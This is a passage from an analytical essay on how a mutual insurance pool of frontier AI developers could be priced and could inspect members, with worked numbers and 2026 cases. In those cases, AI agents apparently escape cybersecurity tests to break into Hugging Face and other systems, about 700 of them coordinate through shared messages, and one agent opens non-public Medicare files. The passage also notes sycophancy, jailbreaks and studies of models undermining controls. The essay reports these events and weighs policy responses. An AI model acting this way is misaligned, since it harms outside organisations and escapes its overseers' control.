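Trout accepts much of this, but replies that an insurer can demand a precaution without knowing exactly how much it is worth. Many cyber insurers refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read. He adds that even crude prices would have some effect. A developer that paid more as its products spread would have a reason to release them a little more slowly or less widely.

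The reply works well where people already know which precautions help. Anesthesiologists could require oxygen monitors once they understood how patients were dying. Developers have no similarly simple device for controlling a highly capable AI system, so an insurer might require documents and procedures that look reassuring but do little. The insurer would also have to check that developers followed its conditions, which might be as hard as pricing the risk.

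Trout also defends insurers' record on pricing. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only about a third of the premiums American cyber insurers collected. When losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, insurers quickly raised their prices. He concludes that insurers can cope with dangers they know about, even when the odds are uncertain, but fail badly with dangers they have never considered. This is useful evidence that a market for AI insurance could survive, but it does not answer Schwarcz and Wolff, because an insurer can charge the right amount in total while charging careful and careless customers the same.

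Claims data may never help much in pricing AI risk because the technology changes so fast. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, while lessons from claims can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. They would rely more on testing each system before anything goes wrong. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the American government require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks. Nobody could check these prices against experience, but large differences between them would at least show where insurers disagreed.

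A mutual that bills its members after a loss, as OIL does, has less need to price their risk accurately. But if each bill depends only on the member's size, it doesn't indicate which developers are dangerous. The mutual could survive without knowing this, but the public would still be exposed to the danger.

### Whether a pool will come into being

As of early October 2026, none of these proposals appears to have led to a working pool or to a law that requires one. In September, Trout published the latest version, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), with Rune Kvist and Dattani, two colleagues at his company. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage the risks of frontier AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Their mutual would enforce standards, have members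 review one another's accidents, and pay for shared safety research.

American politicians have so far shown more interest in voluntary arrangements. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could strengthen a voluntary agreement among AI companies on internal controls. According to Hindustan Times, he said that if staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors. That might make directors take reports more seriously, but it might also make them prefer that staff not report problems.

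Developers could form a mutual without waiting for a law, as shipowners, doctors and oil companies did when they faced similar insurance shortages. But a voluntary mutual would probably look more like OIL than NEIL. Its members would design it to pay claims and would have no obvious reason to give it inspectors or the power to stop a member's work. The richest developers might not join at all, since they can set aside their own money or create captives, as OpenAI has considered doing.

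## A pool of five AI developers worked through in numbers

No AI developers' mutual exists yet, so working through invented figures is one of the few ways to judge how strongly one would push its members towards safety. In a pool of five, each member has some financial interest in how careful the others are, but the sums are tiny compared with what a developer can lose by releasing a model late. The mutual could probably change a member's behaviour only by threatening to withdraw cover that the law requires, and the member's competitors would vote on whether to do so.

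### The assumptions

Every figure in the table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Members | Five, all the same size |
| Limit | $2 billion per event |
| Chance that a member causes an event costing the full limit | 2 percent a year, unaffected by what happens to the others |
| Effect of a precaution | Halves one member's risk, to 1 percent a year |
| Retention, reinsurance and running costs | None |
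| Cost to a member of releasing a model late | $500 million |

The limit is the minimum in Trout's proposal for compulsory cover. The 2 percent is a guess, and it implies that some developer in the pool would cause a $2 billion event about once every ten years. Insurers quoted Trout a higher price, 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year for a smaller policy. But that price also has to cover the insurer's costs and uncertainty, so it doesn't show that 2 percent is too low.

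### Who gains from one member's precaution

A 2 percent annual chance of a $2 billion loss costs $40 million a year on average. The five members therefore cost the mutual an average of $200 million a year, or $40 million each if the calls are equal.

Suppose one member halves its risk by testing its models more thoroughly. The pool saves $20 million a year, and each member's bill falls by $4 million, so $16 million of the saving goes to the member's four rivals.

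Experience rating lets the careful member keep more. Suppose the mutual charges a fraction *w* of each member's expected losses to that member alone, and divides the rest equally among all *n* members. The careful member then receives *w* of the saving directly. It also receives an equal share of the remaining 1 − *w*, so the fraction it keeps is

*w* + (1 − *w*)/*n*

If *w* is 0.5 and there are five members, this comes to 0.5 + 0.1, or 60 percent. The careful member keeps $12 million, and each rival gains $2 million.

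Von Bieberstein, Feess and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard, Risk Sharing, and the Optimal Pool Size*, use the same formula with a retention in place of *w*. If each member bore half of its own loss, a $2 billion event would cost the responsible member $1 billion plus a fifth of the other $1 billion, which is again 60 percent of the loss. A retention doesn't require anybody to judge how careful the member was, but it works only if the member can pay. Experience rating can reward care before an accident, but only if the mutual can tell that the new tests reduce the risk. If it can't, *w* is zero in practice, and the careful member again keeps $4 million.

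### The same precaution in a pool of fifty

The next table shows how the yearly saving of $20 million would be divided in a pool of five and in a pool of fifty.

| | Five members: the careful member keeps | Five members: each rival gains | Fifty members: the careful member keeps | Fifty members: each rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal calls (*w* = 0) | $4 million | $4 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
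| Half experience-rated (*w* = 0.5) | $12 million | $2 million | $10.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Fully experience-rated (*w* = 1) | $20 million | Nothing | $20 million | Nothing |

With equal calls, a member of the larger pool has almost no financial reason to take care. Similarly, in Lee and Ligon's model of a pool with full cover, under certain conditions members' efforts to prevent losses fell towards zero as the pool grew. Experience rating largely solves this, since at *w* = 0.5 the careful member keeps nearly as much in a pool of fifty as in a pool of five.

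But experience rating also reduces the members' reason to watch one another. If a member pays the full cost of its own carelessness, its rivals have no financial reason to care how it behaves. A mutual that wants peer monitoring therefore has to make members share some of that cost. Small pools give members a stronger incentive to monitor, because at any given *w* below 1 each rival's stake is ten times as large with five members as with fifty.

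Von Bieberstein and colleagues nonetheless conclude that larger pools are better, provided that members raise the retention as the pool grows and that running the pool costs nothing. To keep the careful member's share at 60 percent, a pool of fifty would need a retention of about 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for a pool of five. In their model, the share usually has to rise slightly too, because very bad years are rarer in a bigger pool, so members worry less about adding a loss of their own. The result concerns only the welfare of members, not of the people they might harm, and it is of little use to frontier AI developers because there are fewer than fifty of them.

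A small pool may also make it easier for members to keep a promise to take care. Suppose the precaution costs $10 million a year. No member would adopt it alone, because its own calls would fall by only $4 million. If all five adopt it, each member's calls fall by $20 million, leaving each $10 million better off. A member that secretly stopped would save $10 million and pay $4 million more in calls, a gain of $6 million. If the others found out and stopped too, it would lose the $10 million annual benefit of cooperation. In a pool of fifty, the gain from cheating rises to $9.6 million while the penalty stays the same.

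*Pool Size and the Sustainability of Optimal Risk-Sharing Agreements* (Barigozzi, Bourlès and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of arrangement and gives P&I clubs as one example. It finds that repeated dealings can sustain full care only up to a certain pool size. Beyond that size, cooperation collapses and members' welfare drops suddenly. In the paper's simulations, welfare rises again if the pool keeps growing, because members spread their risks more widely.

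Two features of AI development weaken the case for relying on this. Cheating raises a member's risk only from 1 percent to 2 percent a year, so the others could wait decades for an accident to reveal it. And a company that expects the next two or three years to decide who leads the industry will give little weight to lower insurance bills in ten years.

Members may also get stuck at a low level of effort because none of them gains by trying harder alone. *Moral Hazard in Peer-to-Peer Insurance with Social Connection* finds that when each member's efforts work better if the others also make an effort, the same contract can lead to either high or low effort. Protecting a dangerous technique from theft probably works this way. If all five developers know the technique and four have poor security, the fifth achieves little by improving its own. A mutual could help by getting all five to improve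 security at the same time. In the same model, altruism makes members more careful, while selfish members rely on the efforts of others. Rival companies seem closer to the selfish members than to the families and friends that such schemes often insure.

### Paying for inspection

With equal calls, a rival would spend at most $4 million a year inspecting one other member, because that is all it would gain if the inspection led to the precaution. If the inspection had only an even chance of success, it would spend at most $2 million. The four rivals together could gain $16 million, but each would prefer the other three to pay.

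A joint inspector can justify a larger budget than a rival inspecting alone. If it persuaded all five members to adopt the precaution, the pool would save $100 million a year. The precautions would cost $50 million, which leaves up to $50 million a year for inspection, or $10 million from each member. That could pay for a sizable permanent staff. A rival with $4 million could perhaps hire a few experts, who would also have to persuade a competitor to let them in.

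Members may respond to more than money. *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (Kandel and Lazear, 1992) analyses how shame, guilt, social norms and mutual monitoring can motivate people whose share of the profits is too small to motivate them on its own. The nuclear industry's private meetings of chief executives relied on some of these feelings. They might work among AI developers too, especially among researchers who have worked for several of the companies. But an executive who is proud of releasing a model first may not feel much shame when competitors call the release premature.

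### When safety delays a release

Suppose the extra tests also delay a major release by a month, costing the developer $500 million in profit. Lower bills would take 125 years to make up for this with equal calls, about 42 years with half experience rating, and 25 years with full experience rating. Even a precaution that removed the developer's entire risk could reduce its bill by at most $40 million a year.

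Higher premiums would not change the result much. At the insurers' top price of 10 percent of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Halving the premium would save $100 million a year, which would take five years to cover the cost of a one-month delay. A developer that releases several major models in that time could face the same choice repeatedly.

A real delay might cost more or less than $500 million. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, or about $1 billion a week on average, and can't cancel about 80 percent of that commitment. The company can use the computers for its existing models while a new one waits, so a month's delay would not waste $4 billion. But bills this large put strong pressure on a developer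 to keep selling better products.

The mutual therefore has to rely on threatening to withdraw the cover that Trout's law would require. Suppose losing this cover and having to stop work would cost a developer $5 billion. The developer would then accept the $500 million delay if it thought there was more than a one in ten chance that the mutual would carry out its threat. If insurance were voluntary, a rich developer could leave the mutual, release its model on time and save $40 million a year in calls.

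A delay would also cost less if it applied to every member. Much of the $500 million is business that a late developer loses to competitors, and they could not take it if they had to run the same tests before their own releases. A common testing period would therefore be easier for the mutual to enforce than a delay for one member. Developers outside the pool would still benefit, though, and members would keep raising this objection.

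### Harm above the limit

A catastrophe could do far more damage than the pool would pay for. Trout and colleagues consider one that does about $100 billion in direct damage, and they think it could also erase several trillion dollars of economic output in the worst case. According to Hindustan Times, insurers that specialise in AI believe the largest developers' potential legal liabilities run into the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. However, these insurers benefit when customers expect large losses.

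If each event costs $100 billion, the precaution that halves a member's risk is worth $1 billion a year to society. It is worth only $20 million a year to the pool, which pays $2 billion per event regardless of the total damage. The pool would reject a precaution that cost $30 million a year, even though society would gain more than thirty times that amount. Society would recover the cost of the $500 million delay in six months.

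The developer would owe damages above the limit until it ran out of money. If it had $60 billion to lose and believed its risk was 2 percent, it would expect the precaution to save it about $600 million a year, enough to pay for the delay within a year. It would already have a good reason to wait, and the mutual would add little. But an equally rich developer that thought its risk was 0.1 percent would expect to save only $30 million a year. The mutual might have a better estimate of the risk, but it could express that estimate only through the premium for $2 billion of cover, and that premium is too small to change the decision.

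Trout argues that a high enough legal cap on liability would do little harm, because above some level, larger potential damages probably don't lead developers to put more effort into safety. The same argument could apply to a pool's limit. The argument is plausible for a company that has already taken every precaution it knows about. But a developer can nearly always test a model for another month, so it is unlikely to run out of useful precautions when its potential losses reach $2 billion.

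Raising the limit to $20 billion would multiply the pool's stake by ten. The precaution would then save the pool $200 million a year. With half experience rating, the careful member would keep $120 million of that, enough to pay for the delay in a little over four years. However, a single event would cost each member $4 billion, and a pool of five has few ways to reduce that bill.

### Several losses at once

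A single $2 billion event costs each of the five members $400 million. If two members cause such events in the same year, each member owes $800 million. If one member causes an event and goes bankrupt, the other four owe $500 million each. Bankruptcy is probably the normal case for a real catastrophe, because a company that does $100 billion of damage may well be unable to pay its share of the pool's bill. If two members cause events and both go bankrupt, the remaining three owe about $1.3 billion each.

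If accidents were independent and each member had a 2 percent annual risk, two or more would fall in the same year only about once in 260 years. A developer on its own would face a $2 billion loss once in 50 years. In the pool, it would pay $400 million about once in 11 years and would hardly ever pay much more. Its average cost would still be $40 million a year, but the bills would be much easier to pay.

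This benefit disappears if the members share a flaw. Suppose all five use a similar training method that makes all their models fail in the same year. The pool owes $10 billion, and each member's share is $2 billion, the same amount it would have owed alone. If only half of each member's risk came from the shared flaw, all five would face this bill once in 100 years, so the pool would protect them from only about half of the risk.

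Insurers call this accumulation risk. Von Bieberstein and colleagues assume there is none, which they think is reasonable for medical malpractice and law firms. The assumption is much less reasonable for frontier AI developers, which read the same research, hire one another's staff and build similar models. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards also often works on another's.

The pool could limit what it pays in a year, as OIL limited its exposure to hurricanes. If the yearly maximum were $4 billion, no member would owe more than $800 million unless another went bankrupt. But the victims of a failure that hit all five members would share $4 billion instead of $10 billion.

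Shared flaws do encourage developers to give each other fixes. Suppose a developer finds a fix that halves the chance of the common failure. If it keeps the fix to itself, its own calls fall by $4 million a year. If it gives the fix to its four rivals, the pool saves $100 million a year and the developer's calls fall by $20 million. It therefore has a reason to share, as Friedman hopes developers would under his liability plan, unless keeping the fix to itself gives it a commercial advantage worth more than the extra $16 million a year.

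### How rivals would vote

Suppose the mutual's inspectors recommend that a member delay its release, and the other four vote on whether to insist. The extra tests would save each of the four $4 million a year on insurance. They would also gain from their competitor's delay. If the delayed company's $500 million in lost profit went entirely to these four, each would receive $125 million. Even if only a tenth did, each would gain $12.5 million, about three times the yearly saving on insurance. They would therefore have a reason to demand the delay even if the tests were useless.

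Members would also have a reason to be lenient, because the company they delayed would soon be voting on their own releases. If two members agree to let each other's models through, and calls are equal, each gives up about $8 million a year in insurance savings, $4 million from its own precaution and $4 million from the other's, but avoids a delay that would cost it $500 million.

The five accounting firms that dominated the American market had a similar arrangement, reviewing one another's work every three years. According to CNN (2002), a report by Securities and Exchange Commission staff found that these reviews often identified what the staff considered major mistakes, but that the final assessments often ignored them. Deloitte reported no problems when it reviewed Arthur Andersen in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. It reviewed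 Andersen again around the time that Enron, an Andersen client, collapsed after overstating its earnings. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte extended this review to the Houston office responsible for Enron's audit and criticised some of Andersen's procedures, but still gave the firm a clean bill of health overall.

The reviewers may have missed some problems in good faith, since they looked at only a sample of each firm's audits. The firms also did not insure one another through these reviews, so a reviewer had less to lose from another firm's failure than a member of a mutual would. But a stake of $4 million a year might not have made the reviewers much stricter. In 2002 Congress gave the job of inspecting public companies' auditors to a new independent board.

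Experiments have also found that competitors can judge each other too harshly. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, paid workers either by the piece or through a contest, and let them assess one another's output. Workers sabotaged each other more in the contest, and the contest increased effort only when sabotage was not possible. Workers who expected unfair treatment from their rivals put in less effort. A developer might similarly spend less on safety if it expected its rivals to vote against it whatever it did. However, the workers were individuals competing for small prizes, while developers would have to deal with one another for years.

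Members are most likely to be lenient when they are similar in size, expect to keep judging one another, and all follow the practice under review. Leniency is easier still when each member knows how the others voted and an accident would mostly harm outsiders. Members are more likely to be harsh when one of them is about to overtake the others, or when the accused is a newcomer without the votes to retaliate. One example is the Tennessee doctors' insurer that cancelled the cover of an obstetrician working with midwives. A pool of AI developers might therefore be lenient with its founders and strict with a new company, even if the new company were safer.

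The mutual could reduce harshness by setting its testing rules before anyone knew whose release they would delay, and by letting permanent staff apply them to individual companies. It could also let an accused company appeal to an arbitrator with no stake in the industry. These measures would do much less to prevent leniency, because the five members would still write the rules, and weak rules would save them all money.

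## What rival AI developers can learn about one another's safety

Members of an AI developers' mutual could reward care or punish carelessness only if someone could observe it, and most of the evidence is in records that developers keep from competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in 2025. In late 2026 both began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither appears to have given a competitor that kind of access. Two accidents in 2026 suggest that even a developer may not know for weeks what its own systems have done.

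### What a mutual would need to inspect

The last column of the table is a rough judgment of what each kind of record would be worth to a competitor.

| Record | What it could show about care | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Whether a model helps with weapons or deceives its testers | An early view of how capable an unreleased model is |
| Security | Whether a thief could copy the model, or an AI agent could get out of a test | Little commercially, but a list of weaknesses would help an attacker |
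| Training decisions | Whether training encouraged bad behaviour, and how staff responded | A great deal, including methods and the use of computing power |
| Release decisions | Whether managers overrode a warning | Release dates and product plans |
| Incident logs | How often things go wrong and how soon staff notice | Usually little, apart from clues about unreleased systems |

Developers often keep secret the evidence that would be most useful for judging their models' safety. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, a person familiar with developers' past dealings with evaluators says that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for assessing a model's risks. Training records are the clearest example. If a company accidentally rewarded a model for cheating on its tests, the records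 could show how that happened, but they could also show a competitor how to train a better model.

A mutual could start with security and incident logs, from which members could learn a lot about how careful a developer is and relatively little about how to build a model. But it would need more than logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the whole company, including its computers and decision-making, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

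### How Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its own safety tests on four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's. Each company used the other's public API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model, and relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the tests could run. The companies were not on especially good terms. SQ Magazine notes that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to its Claude models for violating its terms of service.

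In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well behaved overall as its own models. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often gave detailed help to simulated users planning crimes or attacks, usually after a simple request. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Some models eventually encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional.

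OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to act against its safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make up facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions.

These results would be a poor basis for an insurance premium, because the company with the worse score would have good grounds to object. In Anthropic's largest set of tests, one Claude model played the user and another graded the conversations, usually without being told which company's model it was grading. One of OpenAI's tests used attacks from people who had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

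The testers could not examine much of what a mutual insurer would want to see. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with the interface that model required. It also could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Neither company reviewed the other's security, training decisions or incident logs. A paying customer with good tests could have done much of the same work, though the safety filters would have interfered. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the companies published their results in late August.

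The exercise was still useful. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, but that a few of the scenarios were new to it. Even findings the tested company already knew about would be valuable to a mutual, because the other members might not know about them.

### The second round that apparently never happened

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report, says the talks took place earlier that year and covered only models already on sale. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

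Accounts differ on what became of the negotiations between OpenAI and Anthropic over testing each other's AI. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described them as continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed an account that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Neither company appears to have published a second round of results.

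Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests some plausible obstacles. Testing shows a competitor where a model is weak and provides outputs the competitor could use to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. Another obstacle is the risk of lawsuits. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer and had suggested a similar idea, said that if a company released a model after a competitor had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous."

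A written warning could help victims win a lawsuit against the company that received it. That threat should make the company take the warning seriously, but in a mutual the other members would share the bill. An engineer who found a serious problem in a rival's model might therefore face pressure to mention it by phone and leave no record.

### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a body that several leading developers set up to work together on safety. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats to the models, and "capabilities of concern". Those capabilities include helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks and acting without human control, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing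 Agreement*.

This arrangement solves part of the problem of secrecy. If one company discovers a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model, it can warn the competitor without explaining how it trained its own model. Both companies want to stop outside attackers, so they lose little by sharing the warning.

But the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes the agreement as voluntary. A company can withhold an embarrassing accident, and the agreement does not appear to give other members a right to inspect the company's records. A comparison hosted by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which companies must usually inform an authority within a set time. A mutual could write a similar duty into its policies and refuse to pay for an accident a member had hidden.

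### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The pledges followed accidents that summer involving both companies' AI agents.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, to which METR can publicly object. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of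 it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors.

METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report states its overall conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was willing to show METR this evidence, but said it was redacting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a mutual, those other developers would be Anthropic's fellow members.

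METR's access also revealed a difference in emphasis that rivals would have missed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but a competitor who relied on it would have thought Anthropic was further from a twofold speedup than Anthropic itself believed.

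OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

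OpenAI also controls much of what Apollo will see. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, and it can withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to hide evidence merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

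Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that none of the evaluators can read Slack, where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

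The evaluators' independence is another concern. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, which it will pay directly, and the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. A direct competitor could have more business at stake in an assessment than almost any other company.

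### The Hugging Face attack as a trial claim

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

A duty to notify the mutual would not have stopped this attack, because OpenAI did not know its agents were involved until a week after the attack had ended. The mutual might have identified the source a few days earlier if it had asked all its members on 16 July to check their own agents.

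Prompt notice would have been more useful to the other developers because they could have checked whether their own tests were safe. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had also got out of cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' systems, in incidents dating back to April. If Anthropic had detected and reported these incidents at the time, a mutual could have warned OpenAI months before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear how early Anthropic could have known about them.

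Inspection would have had a better chance of preventing the attack. An inspector could have checked whether the agents' test environment was cut off from the outside world and whether anyone was monitoring the agents. But this would have required access to OpenAI's internal systems. A second round of cross-testing on the terms the companies discussed would not have helped, because those terms covered only commercial models used through an API.

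An inspector who found a small gap in the test environment might also have underestimated the danger by not foreseeing that hundreds of agents would use it together. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The later call would probably have been small. Suppose Hugging Face lost $30 million, an invented figure. If OpenAI had a retention of $50 million, it would pay the whole amount and the other members nothing. With no retention and five equal members, each would pay $6 million. Trout's proposed policy is meant for far more expensive disasters. A bill this small would not get anyone's attention, so the mutual would have to treat the attack as a warning and raise OpenAI's premium or demand changes.

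### The Medicare files as a trial claim

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

A duty to notify could have made a clearer difference here. If the policy had required notice within a few days, the mutual would have known in August, and other members could have searched their records for similar behaviour. But OpenAI's competitors might then have known about the files before the government that held them did. To avoid this, the policy would have to require members to tell the affected organisation no later than they told the mutual.

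Members could not have learned of the incident from OpenAI between June and August, because OpenAI did not know about it. Any kind of peer monitoring has this limit. Inspectors could, however, measure how quickly a company notices incidents by staging a harmless one without warning and timing how long staff took to find it. The result would let the mutual compare its members without revealing how any of them trains its models.

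The financial cost of opening some files might be small, and the other members might never have to pay any of it. A lawsuit over many incidents could cost more. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the insurance might not cover any fines.

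If the number is even roughly right, a mutual could learn about its members much sooner from small incidents than from rare disasters. It would do better to charge members for slow detection and late reporting than for each incident they report, because under a charge per incident, the company that searched its logs most carefully would pay the most.

### Should rivals inspect, or a permanent staff?

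Trout's suggestion that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do to INPO, has some appeal because these engineers would know which shortcuts are tempting before a release.

Peer inspection carries a much greater commercial risk at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. An AI engineer who spent a month at a competitor could return with knowledge worth far more than the insurance, and might be unable to forget it even with good intentions. The engineer would probably also own shares in their employer, which would benefit if the inspection delayed the competitor's next model.

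Lending engineers to a mutual conflicts with the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. An engineer on loan would go straight back to the developer. Trout is one of the proposal's many co-authors, though they do not all endorse every part of it. A mutual could reduce the conflict by having borrowed engineers design tests and train inspectors, while keeping them out of competitors' offices.

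The alternative is a permanent staff who inspect every member and show the other members only a rating. Large law firms already share confidential information with their mutual insurer's employees in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections, such as showing the most sensitive material to only some auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

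Even a permanent staff could not be sure of seeing everything. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels impossible for now and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors would have more access and rely less on what the company says, but their rating would still depend partly on the company's honesty.

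Ratings would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions about an AI developer could become misleading within days or weeks, so INPO's two-year cycle would be far too slow. A rating would have to specify which models it covered and expire after a major release or a serious accident.

If members saw only ratings, they could not tell whether a competitor's low score reflected weak security or a technical disagreement with the inspectors. They would find it harder to challenge a bad decision by the staff, but they would also have less information to use in justifying a self-interested vote to delay a rival. The staff could circulate lessons from accidents separately, without naming the companies, but in a pool of five, the other members could often guess which company had the accident.

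Delegating inspection to outsiders would waste much of what members know about one another's trade. Members who saw only a rating would know little more than an investor, and a stock insurer could hire the same inspectors. The mutual's advantage would be that it could require every member to accept inspection on the same terms. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers, and that experts worry this may make the reviewers less independent. A mutual could choose the inspectors, pay them from members' calls, and refuse to insure any company that didn't let them in.

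The inspectors would then depend on the five developers collectively rather than on any one of them. Members that wanted an easier inspection could cut the budget or replace the chief inspector. The members could prevent this by fixing the budget for several years and letting someone outside the industry appoint the chief inspector, but they would have to agree to both while they still controlled the mutual.

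## Whether an AI developers' mutual would resist outside scrutiny

A developers' mutual would know more about its members' accidents and shortcuts than almost anyone outside the industry, and it could use that knowledge to protect them. It might adopt weak safety standards, keep new competitors out, hide accidents, or lobby for laws that limit the damages its members owe. American competition law gives an excluded rival a fair chance in court, but it does little about hidden accidents and largely protects lobbying. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful, would remove most of the reason for weak standards, but it would also make a legal limit on damages more valuable to members.

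### Keeping standards low

Trout worries about an insurer that covers every AI developer because courts judge negligence largely by what the rest of an industry does. If that insurer makes all its customers run more tests, it raises the standard courts expect, and those customers can then lose lawsuits they would previously have won. An insurer with only one developer as a customer can push for more tests without raising the standard, because the other developers' practices determine it.

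Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance a year of causing $2 billion of harm, as in the pool worked through earlier. They all test new models for one month, and victims win only 10 percent of cases because a month is normal. If all five test for three months instead, accidents become half as common. But courts now expect three months of testing, members sometimes fall short, and victims win 40 percent of cases. (The percentages are invented.)

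| Average per year | One month of testing | Three months of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public | $200 million | $100 million |
| Mutual's payments under negligence | $20 million | $40 million |
| Mutual's payments under strict liability | $200 million | $100 million |

Longer testing halves the harm. It doubles what the mutual pays under a negligence rule but saves the mutual $100 million a year under strict liability.

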